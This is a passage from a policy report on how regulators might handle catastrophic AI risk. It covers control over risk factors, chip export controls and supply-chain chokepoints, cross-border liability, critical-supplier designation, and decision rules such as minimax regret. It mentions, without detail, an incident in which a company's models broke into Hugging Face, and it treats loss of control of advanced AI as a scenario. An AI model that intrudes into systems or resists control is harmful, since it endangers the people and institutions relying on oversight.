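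The Council of Europe built its official method, HUDERIA, on this proposal but replaced the two categories. Its *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) sorts risk factors by whether they arise in the system's application, its design and development, or its deployment. The methodology in the Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) keeps these three contexts and uses neither "modifiable" nor "circumstantial".

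The new categories group together factors that the old ones separated. The application context includes both how heavily the law regulates a sector, which a project team cannot change, and how widely the team will deploy the system, which it can. The Council of Europe suggests a gradual rollout as a way to reduce harm. A team that wants to know what it can control now has to work this out for itself. Under the method, teams prioritize mitigation measures by the probability and severity of each harm.

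The team considers control again in a step called triage, when it decides whether to go ahead at all. It asks, among other things, whether it has enough people and resources to reduce the risks it has found. A serious risk that a developer cannot control is therefore a reason not to build the system. A regulator rarely has that choice, because the dangerous system may exist whether or not the regulator wants it to.

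No AI regulator appears to have explicitly adopted a rule of allocating effort by separating what it can control from what it cannot. HUDERIA comes from an official body, but it is voluntary guidance for assessing individual systems and no longer uses the labels. Some public spending is consistent with the rule. Britain cannot decide when a foreign company publishes a model, but its October 2026 package included £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Officials could have chosen those items for many other reasons.

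### A dangerous model released abroad

Open-weight models are a hard case for a national regulator. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Suppose that a mid-sized country has no leading AI developer of its own. Its regulator learns that a foreign company plans to publish the weights of a model that can give expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The regulator has legal powers over domestic cloud companies and over firms that make DNA to order, but none over hospitals. It might sort the five main factors like this, with a rough division of staff time:

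| Factor | Degree of control | Where the effort goes | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-synthesis screening | Controls it for domestic suppliers | Require checks on orders and customers, then test the suppliers | 40% |
| Domestic hosting | Controls it | Prepare an order to hosting companies before the release | 15% |
| Hospital readiness | Can influence it | Give the health ministry a scenario and help it plan | 20% |
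| Foreign release decision | Cannot change it, though persuasion may help | Contact the developer and its government early | 15% |
| Pace of research | Cannot change it | Track what new models can do | 10% |

Gene-synthesis screening deserves the most effort. Suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This can stop an attacker at a physical step whichever AI model they used, even one the regulator has never heard of. The regulator's control is incomplete because an attacker could still order from abroad or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Covering imported DNA and sales of these machines would be a sensible next task for the same staff.

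The regulator has just as much power over domestic hosting, but using it would achieve less. Even if it forbids every cloud company in the country to offer the model, an attacker can still run a downloaded copy on their own computers or use a foreign service. The regulator cannot buy hospital beds, but spending a few months helping the health ministry plan might affect how many people survive. Degree of control is therefore a poor guide to where to spend effort unless the regulator also considers how much each factor affects the outcome.

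The regulator puts some effort into influencing the foreign release decision because persuasion takes little staff time, though it only works before the company publishes the weights. Afterwards, those staff should move to other work. The regulator only monitors the pace of research, since a mid-sized country could halt all its own AI research and barely change the world's progress. Monitoring can also show when a control is becoming less effective. For example, AI tools that design new proteins may produce dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on the suppliers' lists, which would make screening against those lists less effective.

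### Testing the levers against the release

The regulator can now treat the foreign release as something it cannot control and compare how well each measure works with and without it. In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000 if the company publishes the model and 1 in 10,000 if it does not, and an attack would kill 100,000 people. Screening would stop half of all attacks. A hosting order would stop a tenth of them, but only if the model is published. Better-prepared hospitals would prevent a fifth of the deaths from an attack, and also a fifth of the deaths from a natural pandemic, which has a yearly chance of 1 in 50 and would also kill 100,000 people.

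| Measure | Yearly cost | Lives saved a year, model released | Lives saved a year, not released | Lives saved per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-synthesis screening | $5 million | 50 | 5 | 10 or 1 |
| Hosting order | $5 million | 10 | 0 | 2 or 0 |
| Hospital readiness | $500 million | 420 | 402 | 0.84 or 0.80 |

Screening saves the most lives per dollar whether or not the foreign company releases its model, so the regulator can start on it now. The next choice depends on the release, because a hosting order saves more lives per dollar than hospital readiness if the model is released but is worthless otherwise. This supports drafting the order now and issuing it only if needed. Hospital readiness saves by far the most lives in total, nearly all of them in natural pandemics, so the health ministry could justify most of that spending on natural pandemics alone.

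This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the chance of release, but it still depends on the chance of an attack, which experts also dispute. If attacks were ten times less likely in both cases, screening would save 1 life per $1 million with the release and 0.1 without it. Hospital readiness would still save about 0.8, so it would rank first if the company kept the model private.

### How control changes

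What a regulator can control changes with the law, sometimes within months. An EU official drawing up an XLRM table in May 2026 would have had to list access to Claude Mythos under X, as an uncertainty outside the regulator's control. Once the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect that August, it belonged under L, as a policy lever, even though the model itself had not changed. An agency that sorts its factors only once will keep treating some as uncontrollable after it has gained power over them.

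A factor that one body cannot control may be easy for another to control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models with a single use of its export controls, which no European government could have done. A small EU member state has little influence over a foreign developer, while the AI Office can restrict a model's access to the whole European market. Countries that host a chokepoint, a stage of the AI supply chain with very few suppliers, also have means of influence that others lack. For most governments, the practical response to a factor they cannot control is to find out who does control it and what would persuade them to act.

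Qiao and colleagues recommend dividing responsibilities among governments, companies and others according to each one's actual control over models and their uses, access to information and ability to respond. This is fairer than holding a body responsible for something it cannot affect. But if every agency works only on what it controls, nobody works on the factors that no single agency controls. In the hypothetical case, the AI regulator could leave hospitals to the health ministry, and the ministry could leave AI-assisted pandemics to the AI regulator.

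Many governments also lack powers they could have. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for the indicator covering data governance, supply chain security and open-source AI. In the other countries, new laws would let regulators control part of what looks uncontrollable today. Seeking new powers can be a better use of those regulators' effort than working harder with existing ones.

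### When "uncontrollable" becomes an excuse

An agency that wants to avoid a difficult task has a reason to call it uncontrollable. Confronting a powerful company, for example, provokes more opposition than writing a new hospital plan. The Federation of American Scientists warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". For each factor it lists as uncontrollable, an agency could name the power, money or agreement that would bring the factor under control and the body that could grant it. Parliament could then see whether the agency lacked a power or had one and did not use it.

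Agencies can also overstate their control by counting legal powers that they cannot use in practice. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. The experts were generally not optimistic that the measures were feasible. They answered in January and February 2025, before the EU's and California's rules for the most capable models took effect, so some of their doubts may be out of date. Their answers are still a reason for agencies to test a power before relying on it, for instance by ordering a hosting company to remove a harmless model and timing the removal.

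The rule also encourages regulators to focus on whatever is easiest to control. A regulator can make every domestic start-up file a safety report and achieve full compliance within a year. If none of those start-ups is building a dangerous model, full compliance will do little to reduce catastrophic risk, even though it will probably look good in the regulator's annual report.

### Combining control with severity

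How much control a regulator has over a risk does not indicate how large the risk is, so the regulator has to consider both control and severity. In the expected-harm formula, *p* × *h* × *r*, control affects only *r*, the fraction of the risk that a unit of effort removes. Private funders apply a similar test when they ask whether a problem is tractable.

Each action has its own *r*, and an agency can usually take several actions against one risk, so *r* need not be zero for a danger the agency cannot prevent. An agency that cannot make a disaster less likely may still be able to make it less harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The agency cannot change that chance, but it can prepare in ways that would reduce the damage by a tenth, which is worth $100 million a year. It can also eliminate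 a domestic risk that has a 1 in 10 chance each year of costing $100 million, which is worth $10 million a year. An agency that worked only on causes it could control would choose the domestic risk and get a tenth of the benefit it could have had from preparing for the foreign one.

For most countries, the largest catastrophic AI risks may start where their regulators have no power. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex technological systems will have accidents even when people run them carefully. It argues that resilience and risk management could give a country a strategic advantage as well as protect it, because what counts in the long run is the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If so, a government can justify preparing for foreign failures even to ministers who care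 mainly about competitiveness.

Preparation has limits, however. If a loss of control left no survivors, hospital planning would not reduce the harm, and a country with no influence over the developers could do little except seek influence through its allies. For disasters that people could survive, monitoring gives a government time to use its preparations, but only if the warning arrives before the event and someone has the authority to act on it. If a foreign company publishes a model on a Friday evening and a hosting order needs three weeks of legal review, the regulator can control neither the release nor the hosting that weekend.

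## Where to intervene in the AI supply chain

Even if a regulator can do nothing about a model once it is public, it may be able to regulate the inputs needed to build it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of companies make with machines from even fewer suppliers. A government can therefore affect most of the world's AI development by dealing with one or two of these firms.

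Governments intervene in the AI supply chain both to limit dangerous AI and to protect the banks, hospitals and other users who would suffer if the chain failed. To limit dangerous AI, an agency looks for the supplier whose refusal to supply them would stop the most dangerous projects, but to protect users, it looks for the supplier whose customers would have no alternative. The same cloud company may meet both criteria, and the agency would then want an easy way to cut off its customers as well as a guarantee that none of them will lose service.

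### From chip equipment to users

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the AI supply chain. Nineteen researchers wrote it, several of them then at OpenAI. Its market-share figures date from 2020 to 2023, but in October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, still found specialised chips to be the most concentrated part of the chain.

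| Stage | Suppliers | Who has power over them | What a regulator can see and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment | One maker of the most advanced machines, ASML | The Netherlands, and the US through American parts | Every machine sold; exports and repairs |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with about 90% of contract production of advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, and the US through American technology | Large orders; deliveries to named customers |
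| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 90% of data-centre graphics chips; AMD, Huawei and others | Mainly the US and China | First sales, but not always resales |
| Cloud computing | A few large firms, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Countries where the firms or their data centres are | Who rents many chips; access to them |
| Data | Very many websites, publishers and data firms | Courts and data protection authorities | Some large collections, but few of the copies |
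| Models | Tens of organisations near the frontier in 2024 | Home governments, and the EU for its own market | Tests and releases, but not published copies |
| Applications and users | Thousands of firms and a vast number of people | Regulators of banking, medicine and other sectors | Particular uses, one firm at a time |

The stages at the top of the table have the fewest suppliers, but those suppliers know the least about how the resulting AI is used. ASML cannot tell whether the chips made on its machines will be used for a weather model or for a model that designs viruses. A hospital regulator can see how an AI system affects patients, but only in the hospitals it inspects. Constantin (2026) reports in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* that regulators have been asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks.

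Controls early in the supply chain also take longer to have an effect. If the Netherlands refuses to export a chipmaking machine today, the buyer loses chips it would have made in a year or two, and models trained on those chips later still. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes. Equipment controls therefore suit a government that is worried about the next decade, but one worried about a model already running needs to be able to contact the cloud company.

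### Why chips became the favoured target

Sastry and colleagues argued that computing hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it has four properties:

- Detectable: training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power.
- Excludable: a chip is a physical object, so a government can keep it from someone. It can hardly do that with an idea.
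- Quantifiable: officials can count chips and look up how fast each one works.
- Concentrated: very few companies can make the chips, and new ones would need years and billions of dollars to catch up.

The study scored each ingredient, and the trained model that comes out of them, on the four properties:

| | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
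| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated | High | Low | Medium | High |

These scores are judgements, and the "medium" for excluding people from model weights averages two very different cases, weights kept private and weights published. A developer can refuse anyone access while the weights stay only on its own servers, but it loses that control once they are stolen or published. The "high" for concentration measures how few organisations train frontier models, not how many people hold copies.

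Sastry and colleagues thought a government would miss the worst risks if it instead waited and regulated how people use models, as it does with most products. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so officials would struggle to find every user, and a single user who designed a new pathogen could do enormous harm. They also warned that a model could be dangerous while only its developer was using it, as the Hugging Face incident later showed.

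Regulators can tell from a count of chips how large a model someone could train, but not what the model is for. The study accepted that small, specialised models could also be dangerous, and any control aimed at large data centres would miss them. It still recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, mainly to protect privacy.

The study's more ambitious proposals included an international register of AI chips, physical limits on how many chips a buyer can link together, and hardware that starts a risky training run only if several parties agree. The 19 researchers disagreed about which of these would be desirable. In practice, governments have used export controls the most.

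### What export controls have achieved

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and tightened the rules a year later. The controls clearly hurt Chinese AI developers and chipmakers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's best chipmaking machines, and making advanced chips with older ones is slower and more expensive. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

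The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is about 70 percent of the maximum number Huawei was expected to make in 2025. If all 140,000 were Nvidia H100s working together in one data centre, which is very unlikely, they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

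In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with a made-up company's name. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, or 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024. Chips can be hard to control, even though they are physical objects, because they are small and valuable.

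A developer does not need to own the chips it uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so they could train a model on Nvidia servers there.

Developers also need fewer chips each year for the same result. Suppose that controls leave a country with a quarter of the computing it would otherwise have, and that better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every eight months. The country then gets that capability 16 months late, after two halvings. A government could use that time to set up screening of DNA orders, but the controls would not have put the capability out of reach. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules.

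Published weights weaken chip controls further, because someone who cannot get enough chips to train a model can often get enough to run one. According to the FSB, 6 of the 25 top-ranked language models on a public leaderboard in July 2025 had open licences. These models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Google. Proprietary models were still generally more capable and more widely used, so the controls kept some of their value.

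The US government has also loosened the controls itself. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, another chip designed to comply with the rules, and in July it said sales could resume. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy the next month. A regulator in another country that had relied on these controls to limit dangerous AI would have found that the US was also using them to bargain over trade.

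Export controls on chips seem to have delayed Chinese developers and raised their costs without stopping them. Nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe how those developers would have done without the controls. The controls do even less against catastrophic risk in general, because they restrict buyers by country. For example, they didn't limit chip purchases by the company whose models broke into Hugging Face, because it was American.

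Using a chokepoint also gives the restricted country a reason to build its own suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, although the prototype had not yet produced working chips. If that effort succeeds, the Netherlands and the United States will lose influence that they could have saved for a more dangerous moment.

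### Liability across borders

Most countries have no chokepoint of their own in the AI supply chain. They could instead make companies along the chain liable for the harm they cause. This would take few inspectors, because injured people and their lawyers would do much of the enforcement.

Liability works badly across borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, a local court can fairly easily hold the local company responsible, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. The firm that did most to determine how the model behaves may therefore be the hardest to sue.

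Tran looks for remedies in nuclear energy, vaccines and other fields. Under strict liability, a victim need not prove that the company was careless. Liability channelling holds one party in the supply chain responsible no matter who was at fault, as nuclear treaties do with the operator of a power plant. Companies or governments could also pay into a common fund for victims. Tran does not propose a particular scheme and doubts that rival governments will agree on one soon.

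Channelling liability to the model's developer would create something like a legal chokepoint, since a few dozen firms would have to insure themselves and insurers would examine their risks closely. But a start-up that has published its weights may be unable to pay damages, and few companies could pay for a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A firm that expects either of two disasters to bankrupt it has little reason to spend more on preventing the larger one.

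### When the chain itself fails

Financial regulators have studied dependence on the AI supply chain most closely, because an outage at one supplier could stop many banks from operating at once. The Financial Stability Board found that cloud computing was the next clear point of concentration after chips. A few global firms dominate cloud computing because data centres are expensive to build and switching providers is costly. The market for pretrained models also tends towards concentration because they are expensive to develop, although cheaper open models may let more suppliers in.

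Vertical integration makes this worse. The large cloud companies increasingly sell chips, computing and models together, and may set prices that discourage customers from buying from competitors. A bank that thinks it has three suppliers may then depend on only one.

Surveys show that British financial firms are relying more on outside AI. The FSB reports that outside suppliers provided 33 percent of these firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of the providers that firms named, up from 18 percent. Firms rated only about 16 percent of the outside systems as highly material to their business. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports from the latest survey that over half of highly material systems now involve outside AI. Outside AI has plainly reached important systems,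 but the 16 and 53 percent figures do not show a threefold rise, because the first is a share of outside systems and the second is a share of highly material ones.

The FSB suggests judging which suppliers matter by asking whether a service's failure would seriously impair a firm, how many firms rely on the same few providers, and how easily they could switch. Regulators know least about switching, and the FSB found little evidence that any of them had examined it in depth. None collected data on AI more than once a year. Even the basic counts are unreliable, because some firms that modify an outside model report it as their own.

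### Designating critical suppliers

Regulators already use this kind of assessment to set priorities under two laws, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime. Both let authorities select a small number of technology suppliers and supervise them directly.

| | EU, under DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three European financial authorities, jointly | The Treasury, usually after a regulator's recommendation |
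| Main criteria | Systemic importance, role in critical functions, ease of replacement | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence |
| Designated so far | 19 firms, in November 2025 | 4 firms in July 2026 and 5 in November |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

The European authorities began with registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. They then assessed each large supplier against the criteria for designation and gave those that met them a chance to respond, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 designated suppliers include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and PwC Legal also lists IBM, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. Overseers can demand information, inspect the firms and issue recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach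 of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about their power over American companies, even where the list names a European subsidiary.

Britain's first four critical third parties were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The next five mostly provide financial data, software and payments (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Each designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, and the Treasury expects the total to stay small. The regulators are also consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). If suppliers pay, the regulators could supervise more of them without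 taking staff from other work.

Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, though Google and Microsoft, which are listed, also sell AI models. This may soon change in the EU. Officials at a conference in Paris in December 2026 said that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). One official said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, perhaps because banks prefer a supplier that a regulator has inspected.

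Designating a company would not make its model less dangerous. DORA's overseers would check whether OpenAI could keep serving banks through a cyberattack, but would have no particular reason to ask whether its model could help someone make a virus. The British regime covers only services to the financial sector, so it does not directly protect a hospital that depends on the same cloud company.

### The price of concentration

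Chokepoints are easy to regulate because few firms control them, but this concentration also makes them dangerous to depend on. Suppose ten banks all use one model provider, which has a 1 percent chance of a week-long outage each year. If each bank instead used a different, smaller provider with a 2 percent chance, the banks would suffer twice as many outages on average. However, they would almost never all lose service at the same time, as long as the providers failed independently. If the providers all rented chips from the same cloud company, all ten banks would still lose service when that company failed.

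A regulator that wants fewer shared failures should therefore encourage more suppliers at every stage. Stan (2026) reports in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that EU officials had a draft plan in October 2026 to name Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. But each new chipmaker or cloud company is another that officials must watch to keep computing power away from dangerous projects. Open models involve the same conflict. The FSB welcomes them as a way for banks to depend less on a few vendors, but nobody can recall them once they are released.

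When the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, any European bank that had built a service on Claude Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for 19 days. A bank running a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers would have been unaffected, but no government could have withdrawn that model if it had turned out to be dangerous.

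## Decision rules that need no agreed probabilities

Regulators can restrict AI developers, strengthen the services that an attack would hit, or wait for more evidence. Each option has drawbacks, and which one is best depends on how AI turns out. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing among such options without agreeing on how likely each future is. These rules often lead to different policies, so an official has to choose a rule as well as a policy.

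### Four rules and one table

The losses below are hypothetical. They are in billions of dollars and include the cost of each policy, such as the lost value of useful products that companies never launch. In the first future, AI spreads slowly and does little damage. In the second, criminals and hostile states misuse it on a large scale. In the third, advanced systems turn out to be very hard to control. The regulator cannot choose which future arrives, just as it cannot choose the outside factors in the XLRM scheme, but its policy affects how much it loses in each future.

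| Policy | Slow diffusion | Wave of misuse | Loss of control | Worst loss | Largest regret | Futures with losses of 50 or less | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on developers | 60 | 70 | 200 | **200** | 58 | 0 | 62.3 |
| Hardening infrastructure | 15 | 20 | 240 | 240 | **40** | **2** | 17.7 |
| Waiting | 2 | 90 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 1 | **12.9** |

An official should first discard any policy that is worse than another in at least one future and better in none. Decision theorists agree on this step, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The step eliminates no policies here, because each one is the best in one future.

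The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, selects the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Here it selects strict limits, whose worst loss is $200 billion. The rule uses only the worst figure in each row, so it would still select strict limits if they cost $190 billion in the slow-diffusion future.

Minimax regret defines a policy's regret in each future as the gap between its cost and that of the best policy for that future, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If AI spreads slowly, strict limits cost $60 billion and waiting costs $2 billion, so the regret of strict limits is $58 billion. Hardening has its largest regret in the loss-of-control future, where it costs $40 billion more than strict limits. The other two policies have larger maximum regrets, so the rule picks hardening. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*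 (2025) reports the main argument for this rule, which is that it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one.

Satisficing means settling for a result that is good enough. A satisficing official might aim to keep losses to $50 billion or less in as many futures as possible. Hardening does so in two futures, waiting in one and strict limits in none. Hardening is therefore a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well across many possible futures.

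The fourth rule, expected loss, needs probabilities and is included for comparison. With weights of 90 percent for slow diffusion, 9 percent for misuse and 1 percent for loss of control, waiting has the lowest expected loss, at $12.9 billion. People using different rules could therefore reasonably recommend three different policies from the same table.

### How easily the answers change

Small changes to the table can change what each rule recommends:

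| Change to the table | Maximin | Minimax regret | Satisficing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strict limits | Hardening | Hardening | Waiting |
| Drop the loss-of-control future | Hardening | Hardening | Hardening | Waiting |
| Make every loss in that future 10 times larger | Strict limits | Strict limits | Hardening | Hardening |
| Make every loss in that future 1,000 times larger | Strict limits | Strict limits | Hardening | Strict limits |
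| Add a worldwide halt costing 150, 160 and 100 | The halt | Strict limits | Hardening | Waiting |

Removing loss of control from the list of futures changes the maximin choice from strict limits to hardening. Whoever writes the list therefore has most of the influence over the decision, and a developer that wanted to avoid limits could focus on arguing that loss of control is too far-fetched to include.

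The minimax regret choice depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If losses in the third future were 50% larger, the largest regret of hardening would rise to $60 billion, and strict limits would become the minimax regret choice.

The last row shows a stranger weakness of minimax regret. Adding a worldwide halt to the options makes the rule switch from hardening to strict limits, although it does not pick the halt. The halt would cut losses in the third future to $100 billion, which is $140 billion less than the losses under hardening. A regulator that cannot order a worldwide halt could therefore change its own policy by adding one to the table, so it should list only options it could carry out.

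Satisficing is the most stable rule in this table only because the threshold stays at $50 billion. The rule would select waiting at a threshold of $10 billion and strict limits at $200 billion. An official has to justify the threshold on other grounds, such as how much the government could afford to lose without cutting essential services.

### Robust decision making

Three futures are few enough to compare by hand. Robust decision making, the RAND method used in the terrorism insurance study, handles thousands. Lempert and colleagues describe it as running the usual analysis backward, because it starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan fails:

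1. Officials and the people affected agree on their goals, the main uncertainties and one or more policies to test, often starting with the current plan.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. The participants revise the policy to deal with those conditions, compare what the extra protection would cost, and run the test again. They stop when they have a policy they can accept.

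In 2007 RAND used the method to test the long-range plan of a Southern California water agency, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. The plan relied on a large increase in groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. Analysts ran it in 200 cases through 2030 and counted a case as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

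The analysts varied six factors and found that the high costs came from a combination of three: at least 10 percent less rain, at least 3 percent less rainwater seeping into the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The plan performed reasonably well unless all three happened together. The agency could then prepare for that combination instead of arguing about the climate in general.

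Failures fell to about 30 if the agency kept the same early investments but checked supply every five years and acted when the shortfall passed a set level. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water early on, which reduced failures to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, the process won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

The analysts chose the cases to cover the possibilities and did not weight them by likelihood, so a failure in 120 of 200 cases does not mean a 60 percent chance of failure. An official who reads the count as a probability is assuming that all the cases are equally likely.

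### Whether anyone has run it on AI policy

The method has been applied to AI policy, but to questions about jobs and growth. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested automation policies across thousands of possible futures for growth and inequality. The model separates automation that replaces workers from automation that improves processes machines already carry out. RAND summarises the recommendation as moderate constraints on automation that replaces workers and strong incentives for automation that improves existing machine processes.

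The method has been proposed for catastrophic risks, but there is no clear example of its full use. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends but does not apply it to AI developers' safety policies, which mostly assume that prevention will work. Mengesha and colleagues suggest it as one way for governments to choose which crisis capabilities to build.

The closest example for catastrophe, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses only minimax regret. It models how much computing should go to safety work, to research on more capable AI and to customers, and looks for a fixed division that someone could commit to before knowing how well safety research works. The uncertain factors include whether lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones and whether safety work also speeds up capabilities. The paper compares safety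 shares from 5 to 70 percent and measures regret in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe.

Using regret this way removes the need to estimate how likely each version of the safety technology is. But each version still needs a probability of catastrophe, which the model calculates from fixed hazard functions. If those functions are wrong, trying every division of computing will not reveal the error.

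*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search through a similarly large number of policy combinations. The study covered three harms that AI could cause through the media, including political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures, which can be combined in just over two billion ways. A language model rewrote short disaster stories as if each set of measures were in force, and another step scored how much less harmful the new stories seemed. A search program combined that score with experts' ratings of cost and the public's ratings of each measure, then kept and recombined the more promising sets.

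The search chose a few cheap and popular measures when the three scores counted equally, and many more measures when reducing harm counted most. Barnett and colleagues varied the policies and the weights but used only three stories for each harm, so their method tests far more policies than possible futures. It also measures how harmful a story seems to readers, which they acknowledge is different from actual harm. The method could help an agency draw up a shortlist, but it could not show that a policy would work in a crisis.

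A small agency could start with a simpler method. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and argues that this is difficult for many proposals. A single story cannot establish that a policy is robust, but writing one can reveal that its supporters have not worked out who would enforce it.

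The main obstacle to a full run is that nobody has a tested model of how limits on developers would affect the losses from an AI system that resists control. The water agency's analysts, by contrast, could draw on decades of work on rain and aquifers. Running an untested model ten thousand times will not correct its errors, so its best use would be to show which assumptions change the answer.

Climate researchers face a milder version of this problem and use probabilities for part of it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 economic models of climate change from the published literature. Within each model, it used probabilities to average over uncertain numbers. It then used minimax regret to compare policies across the models, because experts disagree about how likely each model is to be correct. Similarly, an AI regulator could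 estimate probabilities for everyday cyberattacks from loss records and use minimax regret across rival theories of how advanced AI will behave.

### Precaution in law

Lawyers discuss worst-case rules mostly under the name of the precautionary principle, which comes in many versions. Most of them tell governments to act against a serious threat before they can prove it or measure its probability. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and a leading critic of the general principle, has supported narrower versions for catastrophes. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, sets them out from mildest to strictest:

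- Regulators take account of catastrophes even when they are highly unlikely.
- They also pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. The size of the margin depends on its price.
- In some cases they pick out the worst case and try to eliminate it.

Sunstein later endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, reports that Sunstein considers the rule generally unsuitable for public policy and reserves it for Knightian uncertainty, which makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis impossible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that Sunstein's approach would justify regulating AI's existential risks without conclusive evidence. That argument supports taking some action, but an agency must still decide how large a safety margin to require, which depends partly on what the margin costs.

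Under Kolt's own, more modest proposal, regulators would keep cost-benefit analysis but give worst-case outcomes more weight, and would use a varied set of measures so that one failure does not cause the others to fail. Kolt does not say how much more weight. Farber prefers a tool called α-maxmin, which requires the official to choose the weight. The official takes a weighted average of each policy's worst and best outcomes, with a weight of α on the worst. An α of 1 gives maximin.

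In the table of losses, an α of 0.5 gives hardening the lowest score, at $127.5 billion, compared with $130 billion for strict limits and $151 billion for waiting. Waiting has the lowest score if α is below about 0.18, and strict limits do if it is above about 0.53. Farber likes the method because a minister can understand the question of how pessimistic to be, and outsiders can criticise the answer. However, the method uses only the best and worst outcomes for each policy. The losses from misuse are the middle figure for every policy here, so they do not affect the scores.

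The European Union gives precaution more legal weight than the United States does. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a judgment in which the EU's General Court required authorities to put health, safety and the environment before economic interests. The European Commission has also said that whether a precaution is proportionate "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". American agencies start from cost-benefit analysis and have to assess catastrophic risks within it.

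### Circular A-4

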